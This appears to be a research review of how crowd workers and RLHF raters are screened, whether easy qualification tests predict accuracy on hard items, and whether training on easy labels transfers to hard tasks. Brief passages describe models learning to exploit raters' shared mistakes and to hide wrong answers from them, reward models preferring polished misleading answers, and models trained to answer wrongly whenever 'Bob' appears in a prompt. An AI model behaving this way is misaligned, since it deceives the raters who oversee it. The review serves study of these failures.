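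Alternatively, the hard test may have rejected more people. Morinaga and colleagues report how many workers did each task, but not how many took each test. If the top fifth of applicants passed the hard test and the top four-fifths passed the easy one, those who passed the hard test would be better workers on average, even if both tests measured skill equally well. A requester can't always get the same result by raising the pass mark on an easy test, because too many people may have perfect scores.

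### A handful of workers

Morinaga and colleagues report that every group differed significantly from the untested one (*p* < .01), but their chi-square test wrongly treats labels from the same worker as independent. A worker who misunderstands a category will keep getting it wrong. Even if the labels were independent, they wouldn't clearly support the smallest difference, between 91.3% and 93.2% on the easy task, because a standard chi-square test on the 2,000 combined labels gives a *p*-value of about .02.

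*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes three large Mechanical Turk projects in which the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. If work on the cattle tasks was similarly concentrated, three or four people supplied most of the hard-task labels in each tested group. If four people did all the work in each group, and workers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 4.4 points.

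Self-selection also weakens the comparison with the untested group. Workers who passed a test were invited to the main task, and those who accepted may have been more interested or more conscientious than those who didn't, whatever their scores. This affects the comparison between the two tests less, because workers in both groups had to accept an invitation.

The two tasks also asked different questions, so the experiment doesn't compare easy and hard items of one kind. The hard task was only moderately hard, since the combined labels were mostly right even without a test. Still, the groups ranked in the same order on both tasks, and item response theory predicts that a harder test tells competent workers apart better. The hard test's advantage is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

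### The Masters badge

Workers with the Masters badge did better on the easy task than workers who had passed the easy test, but they did worst of all on the hard task, making a third more errors than workers who had taken no test. A requester who always chose the most common label would have been right 43% of the time, only ten percentage points below the badge holders.

*The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, a study in which crowd workers looked for abnormalities in photographs of the retina, found a similar result. Badge holders scored 0.89 and workers without the badge scored 0.93. The score is the chance that the group would rate a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this is better evidence that the badge didn't help than that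 it did harm.

It isn't clear why badge holders did so badly on the hard cattle images. They may have been used to working quickly through simple tasks, or one or two prolific workers may have misread the labels. Mechanical Turk has closed, but other general credentials, such as a high approval rate from past requesters, could fail in the same way because they summarise a person's record on whatever work was available, much of which may have been easy.

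### Careless workers

There is better evidence that easy tests can remove careless workers. In *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026) asked people to resize a picture of a bank card on their screen until it matched a real card, which took nine seconds on average. The main task was to click or tap on targets, which people normally do with a predictable trade-off between speed and accuracy. In three experiments, excluding people who had resized the picture badly made the results fit the standard models better. They describe the test as a minimum-quality check, not a way to select top performers.

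However, a lenient first stage may remove few people. *Un-Doubling Diffusion (2025)* describes recruiting workers to spot images that mix up two meanings of a word. Of the 7,765 people who began the training stage, 6,477 (83%) got at least three of its five tasks right. The next stage required 18 correct answers out of 21, and only 1,138 of the 5,297 people who finished it passed. A requester who had stopped after the first stage would have admitted more than 5,000 people who didn't pass the second, though these figures don't establish that the 1,138 who passed went on to label better.

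People can also be careful during a test and careless afterwards. For *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses (2024)*, workers had to judge correctly whether a summary contained an error for six out of seven summaries. Yet most workers in the next round were careless and tried to collect payments as fast as possible. Someone clicking at random would pass the test only about 6% of the time, so unless random clickers vastly outnumbered everyone else, many of the careless workers probably paid attention until they qualified. The researchers had to monitor that round and keep only the workers who passed most of its alertness checks.

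### From the first tasks to the last

Hata and colleagues found that workers were much more consistent. In one of their projects, workers wrote questions and answers about photographs, and other workers voted on whether each pair was correct. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone had the average accuracy of 87.8% gave an error of 6.9 points.

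The prediction was based on the first five tasks, which required 14 question-and-answer pairs each, or about 70 pairs and 20 minutes of work in total. It covered only people who completed at least 200 tasks, which excludes anyone who lost interest or gave up after early rejections. Most importantly, the work never got harder, so the result shows only that accuracy on a task predicts later accuracy on the same task. Requesters need to know that, but it isn't enough to predict accuracy on hard items.

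Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers adjust their effort to the minimum accuracy required. They hid three checks among the 58 captions in each task. They rejected work if a worker's accuracy on the last 30 checks fell below the minimum, unless the worker got all three checks in that task right. The checks were obvious, such as the caption "A very tall sailboat" on a picture of a woman in a white dress. The minimum was 70% for some workers and 96% for others, but average accuracy on the checks was between 93% and 95% at either minimum. The higher minimum mainly made people leave, and of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

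Some of the workers who fell below the higher minimum were probably just unlucky. It allowed only one mistake in 30 checks, and a worker who is right 95% of the time will make more than one about 45% of the time. A strict pass mark on easy items can therefore drive away good workers over one or two slips, without showing how well they judge difficult captions.

Workers were less consistent in the face-labelling study by Hettiachchi and colleagues. The boxes got worse as people drew more of them if there was no visible gold, or if it appeared only at the start. Quality stayed steady when feedback continued throughout. All the workers had already qualified for drawing boxes, yet their accuracy still fell as the number of faces rose.

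The refined version of visible gold helped mostly on the most crowded pictures. It gave extra gold items to workers who failed one, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked people who kept failing, so some of the improvement may have come from removing people rather than teaching them. Hettiachchi and colleagues also distinguish effort from complexity. Drawing a fifteenth box takes more patience than drawing the first but no new knowledge, so feedback may help less when workers don't know the answer.

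### Tests drawn from the work itself

A test can be very good at identifying which workers will do well on a difficult task if its items resemble that task. Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) analysed 143,209 judgements by 315 users of a medical app, many of them medical students, in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*. The users sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, a task on which dermatologists averaged about 75% accuracy. Three-quarters of the images were for training, and users were told the correct answers to those.

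A randomly chosen user was right on 56.9% of the test images. Each image had been judged by 21 to 25 people, and using the answer of the one with the best training record raised accuracy to 78.0%, about the same as a vote among all of them. But 60% of the test images were ordinary moles, so someone who always answered "mole" would have beaten the randomly chosen user. The people with the best records did less well on the rarer types, so when every lesion type counts equally, choosing them raised accuracy from 53.9% to 69.0%, while the full vote reached 78.2%.

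Training scores were also fairly close to accuracy on the test images. The 154 people who had judged the fewest training images averaged 37.5% on them and 35.2% on the test images. A more experienced group averaged 71.3% on the training images and 65.4% on the test images. Both sets of images came from the same collection, so this is evidence for testing workers on items that match the work, but not for testing them on easy ones. Hasan and colleagues break their results down by lesion type rather than by how many people got each image right.

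Two other recent studies also leave open whether the same workers do best on easy and hard items. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate the physical realism of AI-generated videos and kept the ratings from 352. They screened people using signals such as agreement with other raters, not known answers, so the study can't show who was accurate on the hardest videos. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) found that 44 students labeled easy tweets more reliably. But the researchers used disagreement between the students to help decide which tweets were difficult, so the result is partly true by definition.

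Researchers could do a better check on existing labels, such as those in the six data sets that Wullschleger and colleagues analysed. This would mean splitting each worker's items into an easy half and a hard half, based on how many other workers got them right, and comparing the worker's accuracy on the two. Many crowd workers answer only a few items, so this would work best in data sets where the same people labelled many items.

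### Gold items that workers recognise

Gold items measure ordinary work only if workers can't tell them apart from the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) explains that this is hard to ensure because gold answers are expensive. They usually come from experts, so requesters keep the set small and show the same items to many people. Workers who share what they have seen can then learn which items are probably gold. If they take more care over those, their scores can overstate their accuracy on the other items. A worker could get 95% of the recognised gold items right but 70% of the others, and the requester would see only the first figure.

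Workers who recognize gold items don't always do worse work. In an experiment by Checco and colleagues, workers who knew which items were probably gold spent more time on them without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. But the requester could no longer assume that their score on the gold items reflected the quality of their work as a whole.

Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different checks so that nobody could memorise them. Workers may still guess that an easy item is a test if most of the batch is difficult.

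## How are the people who rate AI outputs screened, and does the screening hold for hard comparisons?

AI developers have mostly screened raters by how often they agree with the developer's researchers. This tests whether raters understand what the developer wants, but it can't show whether they are right about answers that the researchers would also misjudge. The best-documented screening procedures come with no published evidence that people who pass are more accurate on hard comparisons with known answers.

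The raters' judgements feed RLHF. In the usual version, a rater reads a request and two answers from a model, and chooses the better answer. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$. The scores are meant to predict, through the logistic function, how likely raters are to prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

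The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly, so the model learns to exploit any mistake raters make consistently. This training can also make the model's wrong answers harder for raters to spot.

### Published screening procedures

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), the data company Scale AI mixed benchmark items in with new ones and tracked how well each freelancer did on them. The benchmark items looked like the new ones at first, but became distinguishable as training changed the model's outputs. When picking the best of four texts, raters agreed with one of the paper's authors 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

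Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their raters more closely. Applicants did paid practice comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Applicants had to meet a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers, though the paper doesn't give the figure. The researchers kept checking raters during the job, drawing between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool, and dismissed the lowest performers.

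Across the training data, these raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. On the summaries that researchers had labelled most, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Under a stricter agreement requirement, raters would therefore have had to be more consistent than the researchers were.

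*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models and screened them mainly for how well they handled sensitive material. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. These were soft cut-offs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

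OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. The untested raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested ones, and both groups strongly preferred the new models to the older GPT-3. These results give no sign that the tested raters were more accurate, but they don't show that the screening failed either, because the test didn't select for agreement among raters.

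Anthropic screened raters more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers, so they spot-checked raters' writing instead of their labels. They began with American holders of Mechanical Turk's Masters badge, the credential whose holders did worst on the hard cattle task. They then chose a group to keep working with from the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. Raters and researchers later agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. Good writers may well be better judges, but the paper doesn't test this.

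Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a more elaborate procedure with four tests. Candidates first took a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and needed 90% on the first part to continue. The second test had 42 questions about sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. The third had 31 questions about the quality of different answers, and candidates had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, candidates wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff scored those answers by hand.

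A pass mark this high is workable only if the test items are clearer than many ordinary comparisons. Someone who agreed with Meta's team 73% of the time, the agreement rate among Stiennon's researchers, would pass the third test only about 5% of the time, while someone who agreed 90% of the time would pass about 81% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two projects asked different questions. But a test that many candidates can pass probably leaves out most of the comparisons on which informed people disagree, so the gold items in RLHF screening, like other gold items, tend to be easy.

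### Agreement and accuracy

Whether agreement is a good test depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to more cases, provide independent evidence about some fact, or represent the public with authority to decide how a model should behave. The paper contrasts Ouyang and colleagues' emphasis on agreement with Bai and colleagues' decision to let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and treats the latter as an example of using raters to provide evidence.

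If the designers only want raters to apply a policy, any disagreement with the designers counts as an error. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, required candidate raters to score at least 90% on a test based on the research team's own answers. At first the team and its raters disagreed on topics such as how an assistant should discuss gun control. The team replaced its overly simple criteria, which raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%, which is good evidence that the raters learned the team's policy.

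A change in the developer's instructions can reverse which answer a rater should prefer. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Preferring a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer could therefore be correct under the first instructions and wrong under the second.

When raters compare two proofs, however, the developer can't decide by policy which one is valid. Agreement is then only indirect evidence of accuracy. Suppose two people each have a probability $p$ of choosing the better answer, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

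$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two equally accurate raters make independent mistakes and agree on 73% of comparisons, each could be right 84% of the time or only 16% of the time, because raters also agree when both are wrong. If their mistakes aren't independent, agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will always agree, however often the longer answer is worse.

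Screening raters by how often they agree with an answer key can reject the better rater. Suppose the better answer also looks better in 70% of hard comparisons, and the worse answer looks better in the other 30%. The researchers who write the key always choose the answer that looks better, and rater A does so 95% of the time. Rater B, a specialist, chooses the better answer 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison. Rater B would agree with the key in only 66% of comparisons, while rater A would agree in 95% despite choosing the better answer in only 68%.

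| Rater | Agreement with the key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 68% |
| B | 66% | 90% |

With OpenAI's cut-off of 75%, the researchers would hire A and reject B. They could avoid errors in the answer key by using only comparisons they were sure about. But if the better answer also looked better in all of those comparisons, A would score 95% and B would score 90%. The test would still rank A above B, even though B is better at the hard comparisons.

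Raters sometimes share mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers containing broken web links. Clicking on a link would have exposed the problem. High agreement between raters would have made these labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on such choices had a similar weakness. They tested it on pairs of answers after researchers had decided which answer in each pair was better. It got three pairs confidently wrong, and in each it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the number of presidential electors in the United States as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The raters' own tastes may explain these errors, but another possible cause is that people wrote the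 test answers by hand, which made them different from the answers the reward model had learned from.

Raters who go against researchers' expectations are sometimes right. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary on the news site. They checked a sample of 143 judgements and examined the 20 in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of those 20 published summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. A screening test that used the published summaries as the right answers would have penalised careful raters.

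Adding more raters doesn't fully solve the problem. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, agreement would have risen to 81%. The raters may have shared some mistakes, although errors in the researchers' labels could also explain the shortfall.

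Detailed instructions don't fully solve the problem either. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave people and three AI models the same rules for identifying harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in conversations. The harassment rules alone were more than 300 lines long. In 91 cases, the human majority disagreed with the model majority about whether someone intended harm.

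In these cases, Berlin and Swanda found that the people made two systematic mistakes. They treated the categories as alternatives, for instance by filing a conversation under financial harm without also considering whether it involved a crime. They also reacted to material that looked harmful on the surface, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. However, Berlin and Swanda judged the people by the rules of their own project, which proposes using AI models for this work. Agreement among the models is no better proof of accuracy than agreement among people.

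### Screening since 2023

Anthropic's later reports disclose less about screening than Bai and colleagues did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their methods, quotes the company's account of Claude 3, released in 2024. According to this account, several outside platforms engage and manage the workers who choose between answers. The report on Claude 4 has a similar statement. The quoted Claude 3 account gives no test, pass mark or agreement figure, so outsiders can't tell from it how the platforms select workers.

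Developers also increasingly recruit people with professional credentials. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer medical questions, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, uses an AI system to interview applicants. A medical licence is much better evidence of medical knowledge than passing an easy quiz, but doctors across the profession hold one, so it is little help in identifying which doctors are best at comparing two answers about an unusual case. An interview could reveal more, but the recruiter would still need to check whether people who interview well judge hard comparisons accurately.

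Published language research has been documented more systematically. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Between 2018–21 and 2022–25, the share of tasks that relied on crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25%, while the share that used people with specialised knowledge rose from 19% to 37%. Papers reported training the annotators for only 13% of tasks in the earlier period and 21% in the later one.

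Among tasks that used crowd workers, the share with reported screening rose from about half to roughly two-thirds. The share of all tasks with reported screening of crowd workers fell from 24% to 18% because a smaller share of tasks used crowd workers.

Many papers still leave out information readers need to judge the labels. In the later period, 58% of tasks had no reported agreement statistic, though some of those tasks had only one annotator. Papers that used people to evaluate models' outputs gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that missing details don't prove researchers skipped a step. They recorded whether a paper mentioned screening, but not whether anyone checked that the screening predicted accuracy.

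### Evidence on hard comparisons

None of these projects reports how raters' screening scores relate to their accuracy on hard comparisons with known answers. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters who agreed less with others, but this didn't improve the reward model. The excluded labels may have been informative despite their errors, or the loss of data may have cancelled out any gain in quality. The result also can't show how accurate the excluded raters were, because the researchers judged the reward model by how well it predicted other human labels.

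In the same paper, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same model. If there was always a right answer and their mistakes were independent, their accuracy fell from about 89% to about 77%. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%, but discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

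The paper gives only the extremes for raters, an agreement rate of about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Both skill and difficulty differ between these figures, so they don't show whether the same raters did best on easy and hard comparisons.

Comparisons may also get harder as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was worse at predicting raters' choices when both answers had high scores. This could mean good answers are harder to tell apart, although the reward model was also trained on fewer of them. A rater who passed a test built from an early model's answers might therefore face harder comparisons later.

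GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, offers clearer evidence about accuracy because its questions have known answers. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes the experts recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

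A rough calculation converts these figures into accuracy on pairwise comparisons. If people guess at random when they don't know an answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The specialists would then pick a right answer over a wrong one about 77% of the time, and the outsiders about 56%. Both groups would probably pass almost any general test of diligence and reasoning, so a requester would need questions from the right field to tell them apart. Leading AI models have since overtaken the specialists on GPQA, so even a well-qualified rater may know less about a question than the model they are judging.

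Specialists also disagree about quality. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers decided which mathematical problems about wireless communication were good enough for a benchmark. Their decisions had a Cohen's kappa of .164, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each accepted about 77% of the problems, the share the project finally accepted, they would have agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 65% by chance. Nearly half of their disagreements were between neighbouring scores on either side of the cut-off, so many of them may have been over borderline problems.

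Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found more serious disagreement in ratings of mental-health advice in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, then rated 360 responses from four AI models. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

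Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from .295 for active listening to .087 for boundaries, or how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. By convention, values below .40 are poor. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −.203 for boundaries, which is worse than chance.

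In interviews, the psychiatrists explained why they disagreed about boundaries. One gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist's scores averaged 3.8. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different but defensible views of good care, and that more calibration might only produce conformity.

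That conclusion is convincing for boundaries, where the interviews match the scores closely. It is less certain for the other factors, since the study had only three raters and one calibration session. Both statistics also count consistent differences in strictness between raters as disagreement. Much of that difference would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, because the same person judges both responses. The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more often about which of two responses was better than their separate scores suggest.

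The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. A larger deviation might reflect a harder case or a clash of values. All three would probably give the expected answers on a qualification test made up of plainly dangerous and plainly safe responses, but their scores wouldn't show which standard each would apply to the responses in between.

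## What do proposals for training AI on easy labels assume about raters?

If nobody knows how accurate raters are on hard items, an AI developer could have them label only items they can judge well and rely on the trained model for harder tasks. This depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which means that a model trained on easy labels also succeeds on hard tasks. If such generalization were reliable, an easy test would be enough to qualify raters, because they would only do easy work.

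The developer could train a generator, a model that produces answers, on easy problems and then give it hard ones. Or it could train an evaluator, such as the reward model in RLHF, to recognise good solutions to easy problems, and use the evaluator's scores to pick or improve a generator's attempts at hard ones. Using an evaluator makes sense if checking a solution is easier than finding one.

### Early positive results

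Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested evaluators on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They trained the models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard. Some evaluators learned to check each step of a solution, some to judge whether the final answer was right, and some to do both.

One method had the generator attempt each problem many times, then chose an answer by a vote in which each attempt's weight was based on the evaluator's score. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, especially on the hard levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger of two models got 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels. Plain majority voting over 256 attempts got no more than 46% after the same kind of training.

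Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But the published percentages imply that only three of the 26 additional problems it solved were hard. That gain, from 39 to 42 of the 262 hard problems, could easily be chance. With a different training set, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39. The voting results are therefore better evidence of transfer to hard problems than these results.

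The approach also worked for programming. When an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts, the larger model fully solved 10.7% of harder, interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when it gave a single answer in the standard way.

Sun and colleagues assume in a footnote that human supervision is generally of high quality on easy tasks. Their experiments barely test this assumption, because AI models wrote the solutions that the generators learned from and an automated method produced the step-by-step labels behind the 34.0% result.

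Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found strong transfer in generators too. They used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

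Each $A$ is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data, or not at all. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the "training" was ten or fewer solved examples in the model's prompt. A model can't learn much science from ten examples, so Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out knowledge the model already has.

Transfer was weaker when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

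A model can recover most of the gap and still be inaccurate. If it gets 50% of hard questions right with no training, 54% after training on easy questions and 55% after training on hard ones, the easy questions have recovered 80% of the gap, but the model still gets 46% of hard questions wrong.

### Why later studies disagree

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports much less transfer. The researchers collected thousands of language models' answers to six sets of questions and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, treating the language models as the test takers. They sorted each set into ten equal bins by difficulty, trained a model on one bin at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

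Training on one difficulty bin helped most with neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and models sometimes did worse than with no extra training. Results were similar for seven models of different sizes.

These results are weaker evidence against easy-to-hard generalization than they appear. Some bins were small, with about 117 questions each in one set and 76 in another. The models had already been trained to follow instructions, so a little more training may not have helped much. On one set, training on one bin hardly ever improved performance on another, so there was almost no gain to transfer. The study also didn't test models on new questions from the bin they had trained on, so we can't tell what share of the benefit of training on hard data they would have gotten from easy data.

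Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer partly because they used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Most of these measures correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was .56, for answer length in MATH, but answer length correlated at −.28 in another dataset. A model trained on questions that these measures class as easy may therefore have practised on some that are hard for it.

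This can't be the whole explanation, because some studies find the opposite pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy, as measured by the Lichess ratings described earlier. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

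In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined difficulty by how well a model performed, yet found strong transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train models to act in five simulated environments, and sorted the tasks in each into easy and hard. The table shows the larger model's average scores on hard tasks, and the last column is calculated using Hase and colleagues' formula.

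| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| Crafting game | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| Household tasks | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| Grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

Much of this improvement probably came from learning how each environment works, which easy tasks can teach nearly as well as hard ones. Training in one environment changed the model's average score in the other four by between −3.2 and 6.7 points, so developers can't assume that labels for easy tasks of one kind will help with hard tasks of another.

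The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, whereas Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares four training methods on planning problems. Reinforcement learning gave the best results when the test problems were presented in the same form as the training problems, and fine-tuning on answers without reasoning did worst of the three supervised methods. But the training and test problems covered a similar range of difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence about transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

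It may also matter whether the model generates answers or evaluates them. Kordi and colleagues tested only generators, whereas Sun and colleagues found that evaluators transferred better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) offers some support for evaluators. It studied models trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers learned to identify the truth from the models' internal activations on easy questions without "Bob". They still largely tracked the truth on hard questions with "Bob", even though the models' answers didn't.

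The weak correlation between human and model difficulty partly helps the proposal, because a training set that people can label reliably may still include many questions that are hard for models. However, grade level and answer length are only rough guides to what raters find easy, and none of these studies sorted questions by how many raters in a stated population got them right.

### The leap from rater to model

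When raters label only easy items, an easy qualification test matches their work, so the requester no longer has to assume that raters who do well on easy items will do well on hard ones. The ceiling effect also matters less, because if nearly every rater gets 98% of easy items right, there is little need to tell them apart. But the requester now has to assume that a model trained on easy labels will do well on hard items.

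The requester still has to decide which items are easy. Sun and colleagues could use the difficulty levels supplied with MATH, but a requester with new items may have to ask the raters, and people can be poor judges of difficulty. In Meyer's experiment, physicians' confidence was only slightly lower on cases where their accuracy was far lower. Agreement between raters isn't a safe guide either, because they can make the same mistakes.

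A few misclassified items can account for most of the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly easy items are misleading. If raters are 97% accurate on the other 900 and 40% accurate on the misleading ones, they will make about 27 mistakes on the first group and 60 on the second. Overall accuracy is still 91%, but more than two-thirds of the mistakes are on items that most raters get wrong, so adding raters won't remove them.

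Leaving out hard items can also waste useful training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on problems whose answers are easy or hard to verify. With a checker based on fixed rules, models trained on easy-to-verify problems scored higher, 39.6% to 35.7%, because the checker's rewards were more accurate. With a language model as the judge, models trained on hard-to-verify problems scored higher, 43.4% to 41.2%. Similarly, a developer with some raters who can judge hard items may do better to identify those raters than to avoid hard labels.

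*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that when one model learned from another's feedback, training on a mixture of problems generally worked better than training only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones. Those two narrower sets gave similar results.

### Random and systematic errors in easy labels

Even on easy items, the type of mistake raters make can matter more than how many they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated checkers used in reinforcement learning, explains the difference. Suppose a checker rewards wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$. If these errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

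$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With both error rates at 5%, $J$ is 0.9, so the signal is 10% weaker than with perfect labels but still favours right answers. A systematic error, by contrast, depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a model can learn to produce that feature.

In a hypothetical example, two raters are each 95% accurate at judging solutions to easy problems. Rater A's mistakes are random. Rater B's only mistake is approving wrong solutions that cite a famous theorem, which make up 5% of the easy solutions. A reward model trained on enough of A's labels can average out the mistakes, but one trained on B's labels will probably learn to approve wrong solutions that cite the theorem. If it does, and 40% of attempts at hard problems are wrong in this way, it will misjudge 5% of easy solutions but 40% of hard ones. Training a generator on its scores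 could then make such solutions more common.

Both raters would score 95% on a qualification test made of easy items. To tell them apart, the requester would have to include enough wrong solutions that cite the theorem to reveal a pattern, and then look at which items each rater missed.

Burns and colleagues found evidence of this difference in an experiment that trained models on two equally accurate sets of faulty labels. In one set, they had flipped some of the correct labels at random, and the trained models were substantially more accurate than the labels. The other set contained mistakes that the models could easily reproduce, and the models copied many of them and were only a little more accurate than the labels.

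In a more extreme version, each question included the faulty label as a suggestion, so the new model could simply copy it. The new model then closed almost none of the accuracy gap between the faulty labels and a model trained on correct answers, down from around 20%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors by automated checkers can slow improvement during reinforcement learning, stop it, or make performance collapse, depending on the type of error. The overall error rate isn't enough to predict which will happen. These experiments used artificial errors and automated checkers, so they don't show how often raters make systematic mistakes on easy items. But raters do share some mistakes, such as the preference, described earlier, for answers with broken web links.

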